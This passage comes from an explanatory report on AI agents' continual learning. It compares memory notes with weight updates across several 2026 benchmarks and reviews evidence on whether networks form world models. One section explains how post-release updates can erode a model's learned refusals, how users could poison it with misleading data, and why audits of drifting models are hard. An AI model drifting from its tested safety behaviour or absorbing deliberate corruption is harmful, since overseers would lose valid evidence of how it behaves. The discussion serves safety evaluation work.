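Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This slightly overstates their results, since the notepad did better for Gemini, and Mem0, a system that extracts and retrieves memories, matched the full history for GPT-5.4. A common failure, which keeping more text doesn't solve, was that agents stuck to wrong beliefs they had formed early, even when feedback contradicted them.

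*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using mystery stories, which an agent solves by asking up to 20 questions. After seeing the solutions to six earlier mysteries, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 37.1 out of 100 on a new one, up from 24.5 without them. The changes for the other four models could have been due to chance.

Another of their tests shows that a useful note has to explain how to get the answer. The researchers taught models a calculation through one example and then asked them to repeat it with different inputs. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems when the example included an explanation and code, but only 6% when it included just the answer. Likewise, a note that last Tuesday's invoice should have come to $812 would be of little use to the wholesaler's assistant, which needs the rule about freight.

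The largest of these benchmarks, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), has 120 series of five professional assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished 23.3% of the series when it could revise failed work once after feedback. These figures measure how well the system performs, not how much it learns. Its pass rate on the assignments it reached showed no clear trend, at 86% for the first in a series, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating the value of memory across series would require another run in which the agent's memory was reset before each series.

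None of these three benchmarks appears to report human scores. That makes a gain of 25% hard to interpret, because nobody knows how close a person would get to the maximum. In one of Asawa's subjects, comparing studies of disease, experts agreed there was a pattern to learn, but the systems learned almost nothing.

Because most real work isn't designed to reward memory, *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary tasks, comparing sessions of up to 40 tasks with a fresh session for each task. In the longer sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded about as often as in fresh ones, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate was 5.9 percentage points lower on average. All three wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens in the longer sessions than in fresh ones.

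Some of the saving came from reusing earlier work that contained mistakes. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. Later tasks reused the script, even though a user might have more than 130 contacts. Runs with this kind of fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked whether they had retrieved everything.

### Whether notes can replace changes to the weights

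Much of what an employee learns consists of names, rules and exceptions, and a file can hold these exactly. A manager can also copy the file for another assistant. The approach works for many models. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten of them on 346 questions from *MetaClaw* (2026), spread over 30 simulated workdays. Every kind of memory improved every model's score.

Developers can also train a model before release to make better use of its memory. Froger and colleagues did this with a model of 30 billion weights. In training, they started the model partway through a long session, gave it six more tasks, and rewarded it for succeeding at each task and for how well it did on the tasks that followed. The model had never practised programming in this way, but its success rate was only 6.0 points lower in long programming sessions than in fresh ones. The drop was 21.9 points for a copy trained on the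 same kind of tasks one at a time. This supports Amodei's view that practice before release can produce a model that learns better on the job, even if its weights never change again.

The best argument for changing the weights is that people can't put some skills into words. An experienced video editor may cut half a second earlier than a beginner without being able to explain why, and a note saying "cut when it feels slow" wouldn't help the beginner. People seem to store such skills separately from facts. Henry Molaison, who could not form lasting memories of events, got better over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember having practised. He could have learned from a diary that he had practised, but reading it would not have given him the skill.

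A defender of long contexts could reply that, instead of describing the skill, the editor can put hundreds of before-and-after examples of cuts in the context, and the model could work out the pattern. This might work, but current models don't use very long contexts well. When Froger and colleagues let programming sessions grow to as many as 900,000 tokens instead of summarising them earlier, success rates were 4.3 points lower than in fresh sessions for GPT-5.4, 7.1 lower for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 lower for DeepSeek.

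Notes can also interfere with one another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, an agent that kept all its repair skills in one shared store did slightly worse than an agent that never updated its memory. An agent that kept separate skills for each family of tasks did better than both. More elaborate memory software isn't a dependable fix. In *SCLATE*, an added memory system did worse than the harness's own in 11 of 50 cases, and *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems designed to remember conversations transfer poorly to coding and web browsing.

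Few studies compare notes and weight changes directly, and Asawa and colleagues left out methods that change the weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that weight updates added little benefit beyond replaying old attempts, and Dennis and colleagues found that nightly updates preserved less information than keeping the full conversations. For facts and explicit rules, then, good notes and a moderately long context seem to be an adequate substitute for changing the weights, and often a better one. None of these studies tests a skill like the editor's, the kind Patel meant when he complained that models don't improve on the job.

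### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers test a model's safety before they release it. If its weights change after that, the test results describe an earlier version of the model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made this point at Davos in January 2026, warning that "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer.

A model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training, and it can forget this by accident, just as it might forget how to calculate sales tax. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that even benign updates can cause such losses, so without a guarantee that an update is safe, a safety-critical system needs a complete re-evaluation after every change. Users may also corrupt a model on purpose by feeding it misleading data. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that accidental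 or deliberate drift could undermine rules that regulate a model as it was when released.

The difficulty depends on how many versions there are. Cursor can test each new version of its coding model because all its users share it. If a million customers each had a model that learned overnight, the developer would have a million different models to check every morning. Many methods for aligning models with people's wishes also assume a single model that stays the same, as Stephanie Chan pointed out in her keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*

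*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a system that has changed. The survey stresses that a system can adapt successfully and still become less safe. It describes first testing an update in a limited role, while engineers measure its errors and how often someone has to step in. Such trials are practical for one shared update but much less so for a million private ones.

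*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning after release, replies that a fixed system is not a safe alternative, because the world changes. An assistant that can't learn will eventually apply an outdated tax rate. But developers already deal with this by retraining the model, testing it and releasing a new version. The choice is therefore how long to wait between updates, and a longer wait leaves more time for testing.

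Notes reduce the problem but don't remove it. An auditor can read a file, delete a bad line or restore an earlier copy, none of which is easy with weights. But an agent with a year of notes may behave quite differently from the one the developer tested with an empty file, and an auditor could easily overlook something like the 130-contact limit in a long script. Froger and colleagues also found that long sessions made agents less consistent. GPT-5.4's average success rate on programming tasks barely changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 percentage points. A developer who tested it only in fresh sessions would have overestimated its reliability.

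## Whether language-based agents already contain world models

An agent's notes record what has already happened. In situations the notes don't cover, the agent has to predict what its actions would lead to, which requires a world model. LeCun thinks language models know too little about the physical world to have a good one. Gary Marcus said in December 2025 that they lack world models, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Others think a network can form a world model without anyone designing one, because having one helps it predict text or complete tasks.

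A theorem from 2025 implies that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of many-step goals must have a world model. If so, either today's language-based agents already have one or they are less general than they look.

### The theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents in simple environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and some goals let it choose between two such sequences.

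Two numbers describe how competent the agent is. The first, n, is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle. The second, δ (delta), is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible agent's. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

A world model, in their sense, is a list of probabilities that gives the chance of each next state for every state and action. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who only sets goals and watches the agent's choices can reconstruct this list. If P is the true probability of some outcome, the reconstruction is off by at most:

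error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose a robot works in a building where pressing a button brings the lift 70% of the time. A tester who doesn't know this figure asks the robot to press the button ten times and achieve either of two goals: the lift comes at most r times, or it comes more than r times. The robot must commit to a goal with its first move, turning left for one and right for the other. The tester repeats the request with different values of r.

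| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A perfect robot changes its choice between 6 and 7, so the tester can work out that the button succeeds between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses instead of ten, the range would shrink to about one percentage point. A robot that only has to be half as successful as a perfect one might choose wrongly at 6 or 7 but not at 5 or 8, so its choices would still give a rough answer.

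The formula shows how the error falls as goals get longer. For an outcome with a true probability of 70%:

| Steps in the goals (n) | Allowed shortfall (δ) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 9.8 percentage points |
| 500 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The agent in the last row may do only a tenth as well as the best one, but its choices still reveal an accurate model because the goals are so long. The model can be much less reliable for rare events. With 50 steps and a shortfall of 0.1, the error for an event with a 1% chance could be as large as 2.1 percentage points, so the agent need not know that the event happens at all. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that a tester could learn nothing about the probabilities from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind.

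They also tried a version of the method on agents in a made-up environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The reconstructed models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to manage longer goals.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) concludes that even an agent that is competent only on average over a set of tasks has a partial world model.

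The theorem is less surprising than its title suggests, because a robot that bets well on how often a lift will come must in some sense know how often it comes. But the proof requires surprisingly few bets, since the agent has to succeed at only n goals of this type for each probability.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that someone else could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. The model doesn't have to be a separate part of the agent, and the agent doesn't have to plan with it. A chess player who always finds good moves but can't explain them could meet the same standard.

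The model also need not describe the physical world. An agent could manage an accounting system whose states are paid and unpaid invoices, and if it did so well, it would have a model of invoices but not of cups. This supports LeCun's view less than it seems to, although a household robot would need a model of cups.

The proof applies however the agent was trained, so an agent doesn't have to learn its world model by acting. The agents in the experiment learned from records of random actions rather than from pursuing goals of their own. The theorem would also apply to an agent that learned only from text, if it were competent enough, so the result doesn't settle the argument between Sutton and the defenders of language models.

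An agent could meet the standard without knowing what causes what. Suppose a warning light and a buzzer always come on together. A robot can plan without knowing whether the light sets off the buzzer, but if someone removes the bulb, it can't predict whether the buzzer will still sound. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

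Most importantly, the theorem assumes a competent agent, and whether language-based agents are competent is in dispute. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to train language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond, and says that no general-purpose world model yet exists for the environments these agents work in. Someone more impressed by current agents could cite the same theorem as evidence that the agents must already have one. To choose between these views, researchers have to examine what networks have learned.

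### The network that could predict orbits

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the planet and the sun and the distance between them. His law also applied to problems that had nothing to do with planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

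Researchers trained a network of 109 million weights, with the same basic design as a language model, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its only input was the positions of the planets and sun at regular intervals, and it was trained to predict the next positions. Its predictions became extremely accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, using a small number of correct examples. Its predictions were poor, though the task should have been easy if the network had already represented the world in Newton's terms. When the researchers used software to find the formula that best fitted the predictions, they got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance.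 A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the test could be passed.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb rather than one law. They also gave a smaller test to three reasoning models of the time: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and all three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked. Their failure to recognise where the law applied is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that they hadn't learned the law.

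In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the main failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and given every step its own token. Nothing in this encoding indicated that step 3,000 is next to step 3,001. The network never fully learned this, and without an accurate measure of distance it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

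Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary numbers instead of tokens, and added small errors to the training data so that the networks learned to recover from mistakes. They then varied how many past positions the network received. A network that received 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. A network that received only the last two did the reverse. So the same design can learn either Kepler's model or Newton's, depending on how many past positions it receives.

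The result doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, because it comes from an easier problem in which the sun always has the same pull. Liu and colleagues also measured whether the force could be read from inside the network, not whether the network would use it on a new task. But they found that the network with Kepler's model predicted orbits better over long stretches, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to small errors. Training a network to predict well therefore doesn't particularly favor the deeper explanation based on force.

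### Boards and maps inside networks

The best-known evidence that networks form world models comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained probes, which are small separate networks that predict some fact from the activity inside a larger one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the best probes could tell whether a square was empty, black or white with an error rate of about 2%. Later researchers found that the network records each disc as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white, which makes the board even easier to read.

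A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers also change the network's internal activity and see whether its behavior changes. Editing an Othello network's internal board changes which moves it predicts. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained one network on several versions of Othello with different rules. A probe made for the classic game could edit the board in one of the variants about equally well, which suggests that the network represents the board in the same way for both.

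Experiments on full language models have had similar results. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) identified features that represent spatial information and removed the most important ones. Accuracy fell by 29% on questions about orientation and by 14.5% on tasks that involved following a series of spatial instructions. Removing unrelated features made almost no difference.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested a language model that had learned a board game through reinforcement learning. The researchers copied the model's internal activity between pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves. In 66 of 100 pairs, the model switched to the best move for the other board. This worked at layer 25 of the model's 28 but not at the three earlier layers they tried. Layer 25 is so close to the output that the experiment may have copied a decision the model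 had already made, rather than its representation of the board.

These studies and the orbit experiment partly measure different things. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets out criteria for saying that a network has a world model. A network qualifies if its output depends on a simplified picture of the world that isn't a trivial result of its data or task. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by an internal floor plan. The criteria deliberately leave out the effects of actions, which Richens and colleagues treat as the main thing a world model predicts. A network could therefore have an accurate floor plan but be unable to predict what happens when it bumps into a chair.

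Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks, and their results help to explain how both sides can be right. They took a network that had learned to predict legal moves and trained it to draw the board from a list of moves. When it drew the wrong board, that board often allowed the same next moves as the real one, so the network had sometimes learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves. But after further training to judge which player had more discs, the network was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had never learned to predict moves. Given this improvement, "rules of thumb" seems too harsh a description of what the network had learned.

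### Maps that a model cannot use

The Othello network learned its board over millions of games, but an agent in a new job has to build a model of its workplace from what it reads and sees there, then use that model for tasks nobody has shown it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this, using hidden maps made of words.

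Researchers placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and had four open models read a long sequence of words that traced a walk across it, each word a neighbour of the one before. The models never saw the grid itself. The researchers measured activity inside the models and found that it gradually came to match the grid, with neighbouring words represented in similar ways.

The models could then continue the walk correctly if they did so immediately. When a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, they often failed, even though their internal map was just as good. They had even more trouble using the map in a new way. In this task, the researchers gave examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two squares below", and asked the model to apply it to another word. The open models scored at most about 40% on the smaller grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates,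 several scored above 75%, so most of the difficulty came from using the map rather than from understanding the rule.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if it is present but doesn't affect the answer. A probe would find an inert world model even though it doesn't help the network do tasks.

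These models are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the latest ones. The results suggest one reason writing things down helps. Most people would draw the grid on paper before answering, and a model that wrote down the coordinates would turn the hard version of the task into the easy one.

### Marcus on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra did something like this in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it recorded objects, controls and rules in its own shorthand. On the day of its release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it was "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build and use symbolic world models. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such models, which represent things with explicit symbols and use rules to describe how those things change. In *gpt 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming*, he had cited GPT-5's trouble following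 the rules of chess as a sign that language models lacked symbolic world models.

Marcus described his assessment of Astra's success as very tentative and complained that little was known about how it works. He called the robustness of the new ability "THE key question" and expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

A less dramatic explanation is that ordinary training produced these models without any special symbolic machinery. Astra's shorthand is text, and training that rewards success at long tasks would likely teach a reasoning model to write useful text. ARC Prize saw similar behavior in other models, so Astra may just have improved on an existing skill. Training on records of agents at work could also teach a model to predict the results of actions, since each record shows actions and what followed them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*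 (2026) notes that people already use the term "world model" for systems that predict actions and observations together.

The evidence fits this reading somewhat better, but OpenAI would have to disclose more about Astra's design to settle it. Both readings could be largely right. Explicit symbols may be the best way to handle a new set of rules, as Marcus argues, even if a language model can learn to write them without anyone building them in, as his critics argue. If ordinary training is enough, more of it should produce better world models, and developers don't need to redesign the system around symbols.

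*somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, an older reply to Marcus from Astral Codex Ten, questions his standard by arguing that people don't have neat world models either, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. For comparison, its author asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used to test an early GPT model. This is a good reason not to treat every silly mistake as proof that a model understands nothing. The mistakes still matter, because an assistant whose model of the accounts is sometimes wrong will send out wrong invoices.

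### A model of one game and a model of how things work

Astra wrote down a model of one game. A note about which cell rotates a mechanism is useless in the next game, which may have no mechanism. A general world model would cover situations the agent has never explored, such as what happens to a full cup when someone pulls the tablecloth. Astra clearly has an impressive general ability to build small models, but that is different from already having a general world model.

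The theorem doesn't close this gap because it requires an agent to manage many different goals in the same environment, whereas a player in an ARC-AGI-3 game only has to finish each level. A player can do that with a false theory of the game, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it completed a level while misunderstanding what a click did. Astra was so efficient across so many levels that false theories are unlikely to explain its overall success, but finishing a level still doesn't show that a player could reach any other position in the game on request.

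A written model can also differ from the network's internal state. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) warns that a note about a maze doesn't guarantee a matching state inside the model. This matters less if the harness and its files count as part of the agent, because the agent as a whole then has the information. It matters more when the note is out of date. A model that only reads "the corridor is open" will walk into a closed door, while one that also understands buildings may take the lights being off as a sign that the note is wrong.

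*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) identifies the same difficulty. It accepts that language models may infer structure from text, but asks whether they can keep an accurate, updated picture of a situation over a long interaction without a separate world model. Its experiment compares agents in one small environment, and the paper says this doesn't support a general conclusion. *From Word to World* (2025) proposes judging a language model's world model by whether it stays consistent over time, holds up when conditions change and measurably helps an agent. The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence on the third criterion but provide much less evidence on the first two, because the games are short and their rules don't change at random.

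In most jobs an agent needs both a general model from training and a local model of things like the wholesaler's freight rule, which it can build only after it starts work. Richens and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their theorem. They write that if an agent can't feasibly learn in advance how an environment works, it will have to do some of its learning online, and it can learn only as fast as it can interact with that environment.
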